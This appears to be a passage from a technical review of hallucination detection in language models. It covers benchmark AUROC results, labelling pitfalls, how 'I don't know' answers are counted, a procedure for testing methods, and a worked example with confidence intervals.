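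Later studies replaced many of the overlap metrics with judge models and covered more tasks. In the broadest comparison, OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets with four main models. The table gives the best detector's AUROC for each task, as a range across those models. Picking the best detector after seeing the results inflates these figures.

| Task | Best detector of any kind | Best detector using only text |
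|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.78–0.82 | 0.63–0.74 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.70–0.84 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Summarisation | 0.67–0.70 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.77–0.84 | 0.70–0.82 |
| Code | 0.65–0.77 | 0.59–0.72 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.88–0.93 | 0.69–0.79 |

Results on trivia questions are a poor guide to other tasks, and summaries are still among the hardest outputs to check. Access to a model's internal states often helped detect hallucinations, but some methods that used them did worse than perplexity. Repeated sampling took much more computation than scoring one answer and didn't reliably improve detection.

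The labels come from GPT-4o-mini, which accepts a response if it matches a reference answer. This is a problem for summarisation, because some XSum reference summaries contain statements that their articles don't support. The benchmark also excludes responses in which the model declines to answer. Its results measure how well detectors find errors, not how many errors a program would remove by using them.

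### Counting "I don't know"

Studies differ in how they treat responses such as "I don't know". Janiak and colleagues count these refusals as hallucinations, while Li and colleagues leave them out. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors on hallucination papers. All but one thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

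Kim and colleagues also retested 14 published methods on factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They sorted the wrongly answered questions into three groups: those the model answered correctly under some rewording or change of settings, those it always answered confidently and wrongly, and those it never answered correctly but sometimes responded to with uncertainty. Uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average scores to the third group. A detector can therefore get a good result by flagging answers in which the model already expresses uncertainty.

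One experiment shows how a single error rate can hide an improvement. With an added instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", the share of wrongly answered questions that always got a confident wrong answer fell from 36% to 4%, while the share with some expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A test that counted every response without the right answer as a hallucination would miss most of this change. However, detectors missed half of the persistent confident errors that remained, compared with about a third before.

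The same methods fixed about 30% of the errors they detected when some rewording could correct the answer, but only about 4% when the error was persistent. The overall correction rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions.

### A procedure for testing a method

The following procedure tests whether a method reduces the errors that users see:

1. **Define the outcomes first.** Decide what counts as an error, and count right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" separately.
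2. **Compare with one ordinary answer.** Use the answer that a user would normally get, not the average of several random candidates.
3. **Allow equal computing cost.** The cost of five candidates might instead pay for a larger model or a search for evidence, so test those alternatives too.
4. **Include simple rivals.** Choose the best single score on separate data and test it alongside the combined method. Include answer length as well.
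5. **Check the labels.** Have people grade the outputs without knowing which system produced them, or use a judge model that people have checked on both systems.
6. **Report what users lose.** Give the share of questions answered and the number of right answers withheld. For longer texts, count errors per text and per claim, along with important facts left out. If a summary shrinks from ten claims to five and a tenth of them are still false, it has half as many errors but is no more reliable.
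7. **Give confidence intervals.** Compare the systems on the same questions, then resample those questions many times to see how much the difference varies.
8. **Use new data.** Set all weights, prompts and thresholds before running the final test. Include a new type of question if the system will face one.

### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model's ordinary answers are right on 700 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 300. A new method generates five candidate answers to each question and uses a combined score to select one, which raises the number of right answers to 720. It then withholds the 250 answers with the lowest scores, of which 90 are right and 160 wrong. The simple baseline uses perplexity to withhold 250 of the ordinary answers.

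| System | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Withhold 250 at random | 750 | 525 | 225 | 30% |
| Withhold 250 by perplexity | 750 | 620 | 130 | 17% |
| New method | 750 | 630 | 120 | 16% |

The new method reduces the number of wrong answers from 300 to 120. Only 20 of the 180 errors removed come from choosing better candidates, and the other 160 come from withholding answers. Users also get 70 fewer right answers. The random rule removes 75 errors without making the remaining answers any more reliable, so the error rate is needed as well as the error count.

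The new method makes only 10 fewer errors than the perplexity rule. Suppose both systems make the same 80 errors, the new method alone makes another 40, and the perplexity rule alone makes another 50. The standard error of the difference is then about 9.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29 fewer errors to 9 more. The test shows that withholding doubtful answers works, but not that the combined score is better than perplexity. A larger test with the same pattern would need about 3,500 questions to establish a difference of one percentage point.
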